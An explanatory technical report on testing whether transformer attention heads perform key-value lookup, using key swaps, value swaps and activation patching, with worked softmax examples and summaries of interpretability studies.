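# Key and value swaps as causal tests of lookup in attention heads

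## How an attention head could work as a lookup

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. Heads move information from one place in a text to another. Researchers often describe certain heads as performing a lookup, in which the head compares a query with keys stored earlier in the text and returns the value paired with the best match. Given "mango=wood, pear=glass, mango=", a model that continues with "wood" appears to have done this, although it could have reached the same answer in other ways. The lookup description is useful because it makes predictions that key swaps and value swaps can test. Editing a key should make the head retrieve a different entry, while editing the paired value should make it read from the same place but output something else.

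### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding. Each position then has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream at any point is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel, since it computes nothing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

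Transformers alternate attention layers with MLP layers, which process each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. GPT-2 small, an old and modest model used in much of this research, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each.

The model multiplies the final vector at a position by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 2.7.

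### The attention equation

The vocabulary of lookup came with the design, before anyone knew what trained heads would do with it. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, described attention as mapping "a query and a set of key-value pairs to an output". Their equation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

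The equation is easiest to read one position at a time. At the query position *i*, the head multiplies the residual stream $x_i$ by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query vector $q_i$. At every position *j*, it also computes a key vector $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ from the residual stream $x_j$. The rows of Q, K and V in the equation are these query, key and value vectors.

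The matrix $QK^T$ contains the dot product of every query vector with every key vector. A dot product is large when two long vectors point the same way, so it measures how well each query matches each key.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where *d* is the number of components in each query and key vector (often 64), keeps the scores from getting too large. If the components were independent with variance 1, the dot product would have variance *d*, so with *d* at 64, scores before the division would typically be around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores that large push the softmax into a region where training barely changes the weights.

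In a language model the head also sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which stops it from reading ahead. The softmax then converts the remaining scores into positive weights that add up to 1, called the attention pattern. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results, passes the sum through one more matrix, $W_O$, and adds the output to the residual stream at position *i*.

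How closely this resembles a lookup depends on the scores. If three entries have scaled scores of 6, 1 and 1, the softmax gives the first a weight of about 0.99, and the head returns almost exactly that entry's value. If the scores are 2, 1 and 1, the weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the output is a blend of all three values. The equation doesn't guarantee weights as concentrated as those in the first case, so training has to produce them.

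A head's attention weights must also sum to 1 whatever the scores are, so the head attends to something even when no key matches its query. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads often attend to a default token in this case. That token has a small value vector, so attending to it moves very little information, even when the attention weight is large. Someone reading a diagram of attention patterns can easily mistake it for an important token.

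### Where a head reads and what it writes

Substituting the matrices into the equation gives an unscaled score of $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$ between positions *i* and *j*. Position *j* contributes its attention weight times $W_O W_V x_j$ to the output. The query and key matrices therefore only act together, as do the output and value matrices, which is hard to see in the usual notation. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads, and the second the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes, given that it reads there.

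"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes the query-key and output-value parts of a head as completely separable, and illustrates this with a thought experiment. If we record every attention pattern in one run of a model built only from attention layers, then run it again with those patterns frozen, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because all the remaining computation goes through the output-value part.

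The separation can cause errors, which they found in the weights of small one-layer models. If a single head, reading from the word "keep", raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The words "in" and "at" affect how strongly the head attends to "keep", but once it attends, its output depends on "keep" alone. In lookup terms, an entry returns the same value whichever query retrieved it.

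So the architecture allows a head's matching and its output to vary independently, as a lookup requires. But the key and value vectors at a position both come from the same residual stream, so replacing a word in the prompt will generally change both. This makes it hard for an experimenter to change one while keeping the other fixed.

The literature also uses the word "key" in two senses. In the prompt "mango=wood", "mango" is a key in the programmer's sense. Inside the head, a key is a vector, and every position has one, including the positions of "=" and "wood". This report uses *key item* and *value item* for the words in the prompt, and *key vector* and *value vector* for what the head computes. A *source position* is an earlier position that the head reads from. The key vector that matters for a key item can be at a different position from the item itself, as it is in the best-understood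 case.

### The induction circuit

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. After "A B … A", it raises the logit of B. It does so for arbitrary tokens, including random ones that never occur together in ordinary text, so a memorised table of common word pairs cannot explain this behaviour. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in two-layer models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for them in 34 transformers of many sizes in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

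One head cannot manage this alone. When the model reaches the second A, the useful source position is that of B, but B's own embedding contains no trace of the A that came before it. A head in the first layer would have nothing to match on. The circuit gets around this with two heads in different layers:

1. At the position of B, a head in an earlier layer attends one position back and writes information about A into the residual stream. This is a previous-token head.
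2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its key vector at B's position from that updated stream. The key vector now carries A.
3. At the second A, the induction head's query vector also carries A. The two vectors match, and the head attends to B's position.
4. The value vector at that position carries B. The head copies it forward, and the logit of B rises.

The key is therefore stored at the value's position. In the sequence A B ... A, A is the key item, but the query matches the key vector at B, one position to the right. Overwriting the induction head's key vector at A to break the match would edit the wrong position. In a prompt such as "mango=wood", the token just before "wood" is "=", so a head that only looks one position back would carry over the equals sign. Some other mechanism has to bring "mango" to the position of "wood".

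In a small enough model, this mechanism is visible directly in the weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLPs, to give the label of a queried item after a list of item-label pairs. They rewrote the weight matrices in terms of individual tokens and positions. A single off-diagonal line dominated the first layer's scores, meaning that each position attends to the one before it. The second layer matched the query against what the first layer had fetched. For a simplified version of the model, they proved under idealised training assumptions that 19 numbers describe the weights throughout training. Only three of those grew large, and together they form an induction head. This is very clear evidence of a lookup, but it comes from a toy model that had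 nothing else to learn. Key and value edits can test whether induction heads in large models work the same way.

Copying heads raise the logit of whatever token they attend to. In one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to do this. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found heads in GPT-2 small that copy names, called name-mover heads. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they attend from the last word back to "Mary" and copy it.

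### The prefix-matching score

The standard quick test for finding induction heads in a large model is the prefix-matching score of Olsson and colleagues. They draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeat the sequence four times, and put a start-of-text token in front. At each token in the later repeats, they measure the head's attention to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the same token. In "A B … A", this is the attention from the later A to B. The score is the average of these attention weights over ten such sequences.

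This score measures only attention and does not depend on the value vectors, so a head could score near the maximum and still write nothing useful. Olsson and colleagues attribute prefix matching to the query-key part of the head and copying to the output-value part. They score copying separately, and their definition of an induction head requires both behaviors. Heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, but this correlation across heads does not establish whether a particular head copies.

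The score does not establish why a head attends where it does. Because the repeated block is always 25 tokens long, the nearest correct target is always 24 positions back, so a head that always attended 24 positions back would score well without matching anything. Such a head may be unlikely, but the possibility makes attention that looks like lookup weaker evidence than a change in attention after someone edits a key.

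### Activation patching and logit difference

The main tool for such edits is activation patching, which replaces an activation (any vector that the model computes along the way) in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a simple recipe. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations. Run it again on "The Colosseum is in", but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the saved one. Then see whether the prediction has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". The run that supplies the activation is the donor, and the run that receives it is the recipient. (Heimersheim and Nanda call the two prompts "source" and "destination", and themselves warn that this has nothing to do with source and destination positions in attention.)

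The choice of donor determines what the experiment tests. Patching from a prompt about the Louvre, which differs from the recipient in its landmark, locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead locate the parts that track the prompt's language. Path patching is a narrower variant in which the replaced activation reaches only one component, such as the query of a single later head, while everything else receives the original.

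An older method, ablation, deletes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero. In a typical result, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences when all induction heads were zeroed, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. Performance on the task therefore depended on the induction heads, but ablation doesn't show what those heads were computing, because performance could fall to chance whether they were doing a lookup or something else. A patch can be more informative because the recipient may produce the donor's answer. Such a shift to a specific different entry is called *redirection*, and it is much less likely to happen by accident than a wrong answer.

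To measure such shifts, researchers usually take the logit difference: the logit of one candidate answer minus the logit of another. The softmax total cancels out, which leaves the logarithm of the odds between the two:

$$\text{logit}_a-\text{logit}_b=\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

On sentences like the one about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, or odds of roughly 35 to 1. GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%. Much of the remaining probability presumably went to other words, which don't affect the logit difference because it compares only the two names.

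In the landmark example, the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" starts positive. If a patch brings it to zero, the model scores the two answers equally. If the patch makes it clearly negative, the model now scores the donor's answer higher. Because the measure compares only these two answers, it would not show that a patch had raised "London" above both. The choice of measure can also change which parts of a model look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, more of the effect appeared at the last token of the subject when measured by probability than by logit difference.

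## What a key edit and a value edit should do if a head performs lookup

The lookup description covers more than the prompt in hand. It implies that if "mango" had stood beside "glass" instead of "wood", the head would have returned "glass", and an experimenter can check this by making the edit. For a head that completes "mango=" from a list of entries, the description makes six such predictions:

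1. Exchanging the key for "mango" with another entry's key moves the attention to that other entry and changes the output to the value there.
2. Exchanging the two values changes the output and leaves the attention where it was.
3. Moving a key together with its value leaves the output as it was.
4. Changing the query redirects the attention and the output to the entry that the new query matches.
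5. Matching changes to the query and the key cancel out.
6. Editing an unrelated entry does nothing.

All six assume edits that change one thing and leave everything else alone.

### A worked example with three entries

Take the prompt "mango=wood, pear=glass, cherry=steel, mango=". For simplicity, treat each entry as a single position with one key vector and one value vector. Suppose each query scores 4 against its own key and 0 against the others. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6, the final mango query gives the mango entry a weight of 54.6/56.6, or roughly 0.965, and the pear and cherry entries 1/56.6 each, or roughly 0.018.

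| Edit | Scores | Weights | Values in order | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 0, 0 | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | wood, glass, steel | wood |
| Exchange keys 1 and 2 | 0, 4, 0 | 0.018, 0.965, 0.018 | wood, glass, steel | glass |
| Exchange values 1 and 2 | 4, 0, 0 | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | glass, wood, steel | glass |
| Exchange both | 0, 4, 0 | 0.018, 0.965, 0.018 | glass, wood, steel | wood |
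| Change the query to "pear" | 0, 4, 0 | 0.018, 0.965, 0.018 | wood, glass, steel | glass |
| Change the query to "pear" and exchange keys 1 and 2 | 4, 0, 0 | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | wood, glass, steel | wood |
| Replace entry 3 with "plum=clay" | 4, 0, 0 | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | wood, glass, clay | wood |

The key swap and the value swap produce exactly the same output, 0.965 of "glass" plus 0.018 each of "wood" and "steel", and differ only in their attention weights. Swapping both keys and values restores the original output, but the head now reads from the second position instead of the first.

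Editing the unrelated entry changes the output slightly, because the 1.8% that was "steel" is now "clay". The new entry has to be unrelated too. If its key also scored 4, the head would give "wood" and "clay" 0.495 of its attention each.

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) edited queries and keys separately and together in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. Each image was a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and the question asked for the letter inside a particular shape. The donor and the recipient differed in both image and question. With the donor's queries in eight heads, the model answered the donor's question about the recipient's image in 81.0% of cases. With the donor's keys in eight heads, it gave the letter from the panel where the requested shape was in the donor's image in 83.1% of cases. With both, it answered from the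 donor's panel in 95.0% of cases. Together the two edits reproduce the donor's scores, which favoured a different panel, so their effects did not cancel.

Replacing the values left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases, but this doesn't count against lookup. Gandikota and colleagues explain that these heads pass on the location of the matching panel, and the locations were the same in both images. A value edit can only change the output if the two values differ in whatever the head passes on.

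Two studies observed cancellation. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30b short texts about two people living in the capitals of two countries. They found that the model attaches an internal tag, called a binding label, to each person and to the matching country. Exchanging the labels on the people cut accuracy from at least 99% to at most 1%, and exchanging those on the countries cut it to at most 3%. Exchanging both restored it to at least 97%.

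*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In the paper's account, Llama-3-70B marks characters and objects by order of mention and copies the marks to two places. The copy beside the drink acts as an address, and the copy at the end of the prompt acts as a pointer to it. Changing the original marks should alter both copies, so they still match and the answer stays the same. When Prakash and colleagues froze the state at the drink, which holds the address, the same change switched the answer to the other drink.

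### Failed retrieval and redirection

Now suppose an experimenter overwrites the key for "mango" with a vector that matches nothing. All three scores are then 0, so each entry gets a weight of one third, and the head returns an equal blend of "wood", "glass" and "steel". This is *failed retrieval*, because the output no longer singles out the right answer or any other. A key swap instead causes redirection, where the head returns "glass".

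The logit difference separates these outcomes. Suppose the head adds *c* times its attention weight on an entry to the logit of that entry's value item. Before any edit, it contributes 0.947*c* to the logit of "wood" minus that of "glass". Overwriting the key reduces this contribution to 0, while exchanging the keys changes it to −0.947*c*. Like ablation, failed retrieval is fairly weak evidence for lookup because it shows that the key mattered, but not that the head would have followed the key elsewhere.

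In a real head, the weights after a failed match probably won't be equal thirds, because heads often attend to a default token when nothing matches. If we add a start-of-text token to the example, with a fixed score of 2 and a value vector close to zero, it gets a weight of 0.115 while the match is intact, and "wood" keeps 0.853. Without the match, the start-of-text token gets 0.711 and each entry gets 0.096, so the head's output is very small.

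Feng and Steinhardt found a result closer to the equal blend in the whole model's predictions. They replaced the activations for one person and the matching country with those for a new person and country. The model then gave the new country when asked about the new person, but its predictions were roughly uniform when asked about the old person, who no longer matched any entry.

Deleting a component can leave a model's accuracy unchanged even when the component's output determines which entry the model retrieves. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied hybrid models, in which only a few layers use ordinary attention and the rest compress earlier text into a state of fixed size. They gave Qwen3.5-9B dictionaries of eight entries and asked for one value. Zeroing the block of compressing layers just before the critical attention layer cut that layer's attention to the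 right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers made up for the loss. They then replaced the block's output at the last position with its output from a prompt that asked about another entry. The attention moved to that other entry, and the model returned its value in 99% of prompt pairs.

Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, draw a similar distinction. They compare failed matching, when the content is still stored, to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. They compare successful matching with the wrong content to hallucination. In one experiment they set the key vectors of important words to zero, which they describe as equivalent to stopping any word from attending to them. That isn't quite right, because a zero key vector gives a score of 0, not minus infinity. In the example, a zeroed key would still receive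 a third of the attention. In a head whose other scores were all negative, it would receive the largest share.

*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) describes a cleaner way to block a key, by removing its position from the softmax so that the other weights grow to fill the gap. Removing the key for "mango" would leave "glass" and "steel" with a weight of one half each. The paper applies this test to a head in Qwen3-14B and rightly concludes only that the head acts through what it reads at an earlier mention, since the test doesn't establish that the identity of the item there matters.

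Even a shift towards the donor's answer needs a control. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes a head in a Qwen model that appeared to handle addition. Moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the score of the donor's answer, but a matched control that kept the computation the same raised it more. The activation carried broad information about the prompt rather than information specific to addition.

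### Three rival accounts

A head can attend to the right entry or help produce the right answer without matching a query to a key item. It might follow a *position pointer* to a place such as the first entry, whatever is written there. It might pass on a *carried answer* that earlier layers have already retrieved. Or it might compute a *fixed average*, in which each position's weight does not depend on the queries or keys.

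All of these are plausible. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer transformers with one head per layer on two puzzles. In one puzzle, each number set how many places to step back. In the other, each letter led to an earlier pair beginning with the same letter. Most heads learned one of three functions: stepping back by a given distance, retrieving by symbol, or preserving what a position already held. These correspond closely to a position pointer, a lookup and a carried answer.

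Fixed averages can also reproduce much of what heads contribute. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replaced every head with its average behaviour over a large body of text, where the average depends on the current token but on nothing else in the prompt. Early in training, the replacement left the loss unchanged in three models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It began to raise the loss around the time that induction appeared. They also cite Raganato and colleagues (2020), who gave all but one head in each encoder layer of a translation model a fixed positional pattern without losing quality.

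The next table shows the edits applied to the mango example, assuming they affect only this head. The position pointer initially points to entry 1, and the fixed average weights the three entries equally.

| Edit | Lookup | Position pointer | Carried answer | Fixed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange keys 1 and 2 | Attention moves to entry 2; "glass" | No change | No change | No change |
| Exchange values 1 and 2 | Attention stays; "glass" | Attention stays; "glass" | No change | No change |
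| Exchange both | Attention moves to entry 2; "wood" | Attention stays; "glass" | No change | No change |
| Change the query to "pear" | Attention moves to entry 2; "glass" | Attention moves to entry 2; "glass" | No change | No change |
| Change the query to "pear" and exchange keys 1 and 2 | Attention stays; "wood" | Attention moves to entry 2; "glass" | No change | No change |
| Replace entry 3 with "plum=clay" | Almost no change | Almost no change | No change | A third of the blend changes |
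| Overwrite key 1 with one that matches nothing | Attention spreads evenly; equal blend | No change | No change | No change |

An edit early enough in the model could still change a carried answer, because it would affect the layers that compute the answer. A value swap would also change the output of a fixed average with unequal weights.

The query edit gives the same result for lookup and for a position pointer if the new query comes from a prompt with its entries in the same order. Zeng and colleagues used such prompts, so their 99% is compatible with a position pointer. The two prompts also had the same values, so an answer carried over with the query could have produced the same output. Two findings count against a carried answer. Attention moved to the new entry, and retrieval stayed at chance when they cut the model off before the key attention layer.

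Using a donor with different values shows more directly whether a state contains the answer itself. In one test, Prakash and colleagues replaced the state at the last position of a recipient story with the donor's. The recipient story mentioned beer and coffee, and its right answer was "coffee", while the donor's was "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, the replacement changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong for both stories, because the donor's state contained a pointer that the model followed in the recipient's story. After layer 56, the same replacement gave "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the state contained the answer itself.

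In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested for a pointer to a specific item using a donor prompt whose answer, "cod", appeared nowhere in the recipient prompt. If the donor's state already contained the answer, patching it in should have made the model say "cod". In Gemma-2-2b, patching just before retrieval didn't produce "cod", but patching one layer later did. The later result rules out a general bias against naming items absent from the prompt.

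### Why a value swap cannot detect a position pointer

Two rows are enough to show the problem. The query is A, and in the original prompt the answer is 1.

| Prompt | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A 1 | B 2 |
| Keys exchanged | B 1 | A 2 |
| Values exchanged | A 2 | B 1 |

Both edits pair A with 2 and B with 1, but in different rows. Suppose the head keeps its query from the original prompt. After the value swap, a head that matches content finds A in row 1 and returns 2, and a head that follows a pointer to row 1 also returns 2. After the key swap, the content-matching head finds A in row 2 and returns 2, while the pointer-following head still reads row 1 and returns 1. Only the key swap, therefore, can distinguish content matching from a position pointer.

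Keeping the original query is essential. If an experimenter rewrites the prompt as "B 1, A 2" and reruns the whole model, earlier layers can compute a new pointer to row 2, and both accounts predict 2. Exchanging whole key vectors can cause a similar problem if they contain a marker for the row, because the marker moves with the rest of the vector and the pointer follows it.

*The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for matching with the same rearrangement, turning "AB … CD" into "CB … AD". It looks for copying by replacing the values B and D with new tokens while holding the keys, the query and the attention weights fixed.

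### How far attention has to move

Real heads can be much softer than the one in the example, and no particular weight marks the point where a blend becomes a lookup. The weight also depends on the length of the list. If the match scores 4 and everything else scores 0, the matching entry gets 0.965 of the attention among three entries, 0.886 among eight and only 0.176 among 256, even though it always gets about 55 times the weight of any other entry. With a cutoff of 0.5, the same head would count as a lookup in short prompts but not in long ones.

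*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) treats the resemblance as a matter of degree. It describes keys as roles and values as the things that fill them, and argues that attention comes closest to exact retrieval when the keys are nearly orthogonal and the weights are concentrated. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but the arithmetic supports its point about keys. If the key for "pear" resembled the key for "mango" enough to score 2, the weights would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the value for "pear" would make up nearly 12% of the output.

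A key swap can test whether attention follows the keys, regardless of how concentrated that attention is. Swapping the keys of entries 1 and 2 swaps their scores, so entry 2 should end up with the weight that entry 1 had. A head with weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 passes if they become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, even though its output is a blend of values both before and after the swap.

A smaller shift is harder to interpret. A head might give an entry 2 points for matching the query and 2 points for coming first. If the matching entry comes first in the original prompt, the scores are 4, 0 and 0, which a pure lookup could also produce. After a key swap they are 2, 2 and 0, which gives weights of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. But a pure lookup would produce the same tie if the edit moved each of the two keys only halfway to the other. The tie alone doesn't show whether the head mixes position with content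 or the edit was incomplete. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did find mixed cases when they crossed position with content.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, measure this with two scores. They exchange blocks of the prompt and use cosine similarity to compare the attention before and after. The symbolic score is high if attention moves with the blocks, and the positional score is high if attention stays at the same positions. If entries 1 and 2 were exchanged, the pure lookup in the worked example would get a symbolic score of 1 and a positional score of 0.04. The softer head with a weight of 0.58 would also get a symbolic score of 1, but its positional score would be about 0.65, even though position doesn't affect its attention.

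They also proved a limit on how far a head can satisfy both descriptions. Let $\lambda$ stand for the head's attention scores on the earlier positions. Let $\delta_{\text{pos}}$ be the change in the score at a position when a different item occupies it, and $\delta_{\text{sym}}$ the change in an item's score when it moves to a different position. Averaged over all rearrangements,

$$\text{Var}(\lambda)\le \overline{\delta_{\text{pos}}^2}+\overline{\delta_{\text{sym}}^2}$$

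In the worked example, the variance is 3.56 and the averages on the right are 7.11 and 0. If both averages were 0, the variance must be 0 too, so every entry would get the same score and the attention would be uniform. A fixed average with equal weights therefore scores high on both measures, so a high symbolic score alone is not evidence of lookup. The models Urrutia and colleagues trained on the number and letter puzzles started out this way, with both scores high because attention was still uniform.

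A shift in attention is not enough to show lookup unless the output also shifts. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) illustrates that a head with a weight of 0.30 on the right words can contribute nothing to the answer, while another with a weight of 0.08 contributes to it.

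## How the edits are made and what controls they need

Few edits to a transformer are as clean as the six predictions assume, and how much else changes depends on where the experimenter intervenes.

### From the prompt's words to the attention weights

The easiest edit is to rewrite the prompt, for example from "mango=wood, pear=glass" to "pear=wood, mango=glass". But a new word generally changes both the key vector and the value vector at its position. It also changes the vectors at later positions, because earlier layers have already moved information about the word there. *PatchKV* (2026), an engineering paper on reusing a model's stored keys and values after someone edits a long prompt, notes that replacing a passage can change both vectors at every later token, even where the text is the same. Those tokens include the final "=", where the head computes its query, so the query can change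 too. A word edit can therefore show that the model as a whole uses the pairing of "mango" with "wood", but it provides little evidence about any one head.

Replacing the residual state at one position is narrower, because earlier layers and the other positions in that layer keep their original states. Every later layer still computes keys, values and queries from the new state, though. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares this edit with replacing the states at all positions of one layer. Replacing them all makes the output exactly the donor's, because no other information about the input gets past that layer. When only one position is replaced, the model still uses the recipient's states at every other position. In one of the paper's examples, two film reviews differed in two words, and replacing the state at either word in an early layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer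 about half as far as replacing the whole layer.

Patching one head's key vectors changes only that head's attention scores, and patching its value vectors changes only what the head returns. Either change then reaches later layers through the head's output. The mango example assumed these edits.

Path patching can go further and change one ingredient of the key. It isolates what *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of the language model Chinchilla, calls the direct effect of one component on another, which excludes any effect by way of a third. For an induction head, the experimenter would replace the previous-token head's output only where the induction head's keys read it. If the earlier head adds $o_j$ at position *j* in the recipient and $o_j'$ in the donor, the edited key is

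$$k_j' = W_K\,(x_j - o_j + o_j')$$

Ignoring the normalisation that most models apply first, the induction head's edited key is its key matrix applied to the residual state, with the previous-token head's output swapped for the donor's. The induction head computes its query and values from the unedited states. If attention moves, the match depends on what the previous-token head wrote. Patching the whole key can't establish that, because the donor's key may also differ in other ways.

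Finally, an experimenter can overwrite the attention weights. This bypasses the matching, so it tests only what the head writes when it reads from a given place. A common version is to block a position, which raises all the other weights. Gandikota and colleagues did this to 16 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that carry the location of the matching panel to the end of the prompt. When they blocked these heads from reading the text, the model kept its original answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they did the same to random heads in the same layers.

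Researchers often start with coarse edits and then narrow down. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) first patched the residual state at each of 15 positions in every layer of GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. This showed that the last position mattered in the late layers, and Munigety then patched individual heads there.

### A key patch and a value patch in one head

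Take "mango=wood, pear=glass, cherry=steel, mango=" as the recipient. For a key patch, a suitable donor is "pear=wood, mango=glass, cherry=steel, mango=", which exchanges two key items. For a value patch, it is "mango=glass, pear=wood, cherry=steel, mango=". The procedure is then:

1. Check that the prompts have the same number of tokens, that corresponding words are at the same positions, and that the model answers all of them correctly.
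2. Run the donor and save the head's key vectors, or its value vectors, at every position in the first two entries. The position that matters may not be that of the key item itself, as in the induction circuit.
3. Run the recipient up to the head. For a key patch, recompute the scores using the recipient's query and the donor's keys, apply the softmax, and use the resulting weights on the recipient's values. For a value patch, keep the recipient's weights and substitute the donor's values.
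4. Let the rest of the model run normally, and record the logits and the attention.

The value patch can be written as a correction to the head's output *o*, before the output matrix. If $\alpha_j$ is the recipient's attention weight on position *j*, then

$$o' = o + \sum_j \alpha_j\,(v_j' - v_j)$$

Holding the attention weights fixed makes no difference when editing values within one head, because the values don't enter the softmax. Fixing the weights matters when an experimenter edits heads in several layers. Changing an early head's output alters the queries and keys of later heads, so their attention weights could also change, and the experiment would no longer be a pure value edit.

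Gandikota and colleagues used this formula on 32 heads that fetch the letter from a panel. When they swapped in the donor image's values, the model gave the donor's letter from the recipient's panel in 93.7% of cases. Replacing image values therefore changed the answer for these heads, although it had not done so for the heads that work out which panel matches.

Their experiment included controls that such patches need. The donor's and recipient's questions differed at exactly one token, the name of the shape. They kept a pair of prompts only if the model answered both correctly and if every outcome they wanted to distinguish would produce a different letter. They also checked that the patching code reproduced the model's ordinary letter scores when it had nothing to patch. With 1,152 heads to search, some would look important by chance, so they used 200 pairs to rank the heads, another 100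 to choose how many heads to use, and 500 new pairs for the reported results.

### Position encodings and shared keys

Many current models encode position by rotating each query and key vector through angles that depend on its position in the text. If $R_j$ is the rotation at position *j*, the score between a query at *i* and a key at *j* is

$$(R_i q)^T (R_j k) = q^T R_{j-i}\, k$$

so it depends on the content of the two vectors and the distance between them. An experimenter who copies a key from position 2 to position 6 without correcting for this leaves the old rotation in place. The head then scores the key as if it were still at position 2. The correction is to undo the old rotation and apply the new one:

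$$k_{\text{new}} = R_6 R_2^{-1} k_{\text{old}}$$

Values need no such correction because the model doesn't rotate them. But *PatchKV* notes that correcting a key's rotation does not update its content. If an earlier layer marked "mango" as the first item in the list, that mark is still in the key after the move. GPT-2 has a similar difficulty because it adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, and a rotation can't remove that vector.

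A donor with matching positions avoids most of this. In the donor above, the model computed the "mango" key in the second entry, so the key carries that entry's rotation and any mark for second place. A head that follows a pointer to the first entry would therefore keep reading the first entry after the patch. Exchanging two key vectors within the recipient would have moved the marks too.

Many models use grouped-query attention, in which heads share keys and values to save memory. Qwen3-VL-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads read each set. Overwriting a stored key would change the attention of all four, and an experimenter could credit one head with an effect that came from another. Gandikota and colleagues avoided this by recomputing only the chosen head's attention scores on the image, using the recipient's query and the donor's image keys.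 They did not change the shared keys, the head's scores on the text or its values. The value formula avoids the same problem because it corrects one head's output without changing the values that the others read.

### Measuring the effect

The basic measure is the change in logit difference between two candidate answers. Researchers often divide it by the gap between the unedited runs to get the share of the effect recovered:

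$$\text{share}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{recipient}}}{LD_{\text{donor}}-LD_{\text{recipient}}}$$

A share of 0 means that the patch left the recipient's logit difference unchanged, and a share of 1 means that the patch moved it all the way to the donor's. Munigety found a share of 1.02 for one name-mover head in GPT-2 small. Another head had a strongly negative share, so the effects of different heads partly cancel, and a share near 1 for one head doesn't mean that the others had no effect.

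The share breaks down when the predicted answer is wrong in both unedited runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, patched information about name order between "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" versions of the same sentence. The right answer was "Mary" in both, while a successful patch should produce "John". The gap between donor and recipient was therefore close to zero. They used the fractional decrease instead:

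$$1-\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{recipient}}}$$

In the mango example, considering only the head's own contribution, failed retrieval reduces the logit difference by 100% because the two answers tie. A complete key swap reduces it by 200% because the difference reverses. A decrease of up to 100% can therefore result from damage alone, and only a larger decrease means that the other answer has overtaken the original.

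Interchange accuracy is the proportion of prompt pairs in which the patched model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. It is easy to interpret but can miss consistent effects. One patch by Makelov and colleagues reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average but changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases. Several heads often contribute to one answer, so a key swap in a single head could redirect that head completely and still leave the model's answer unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere, but it could also mean that other heads compensated for the edit.

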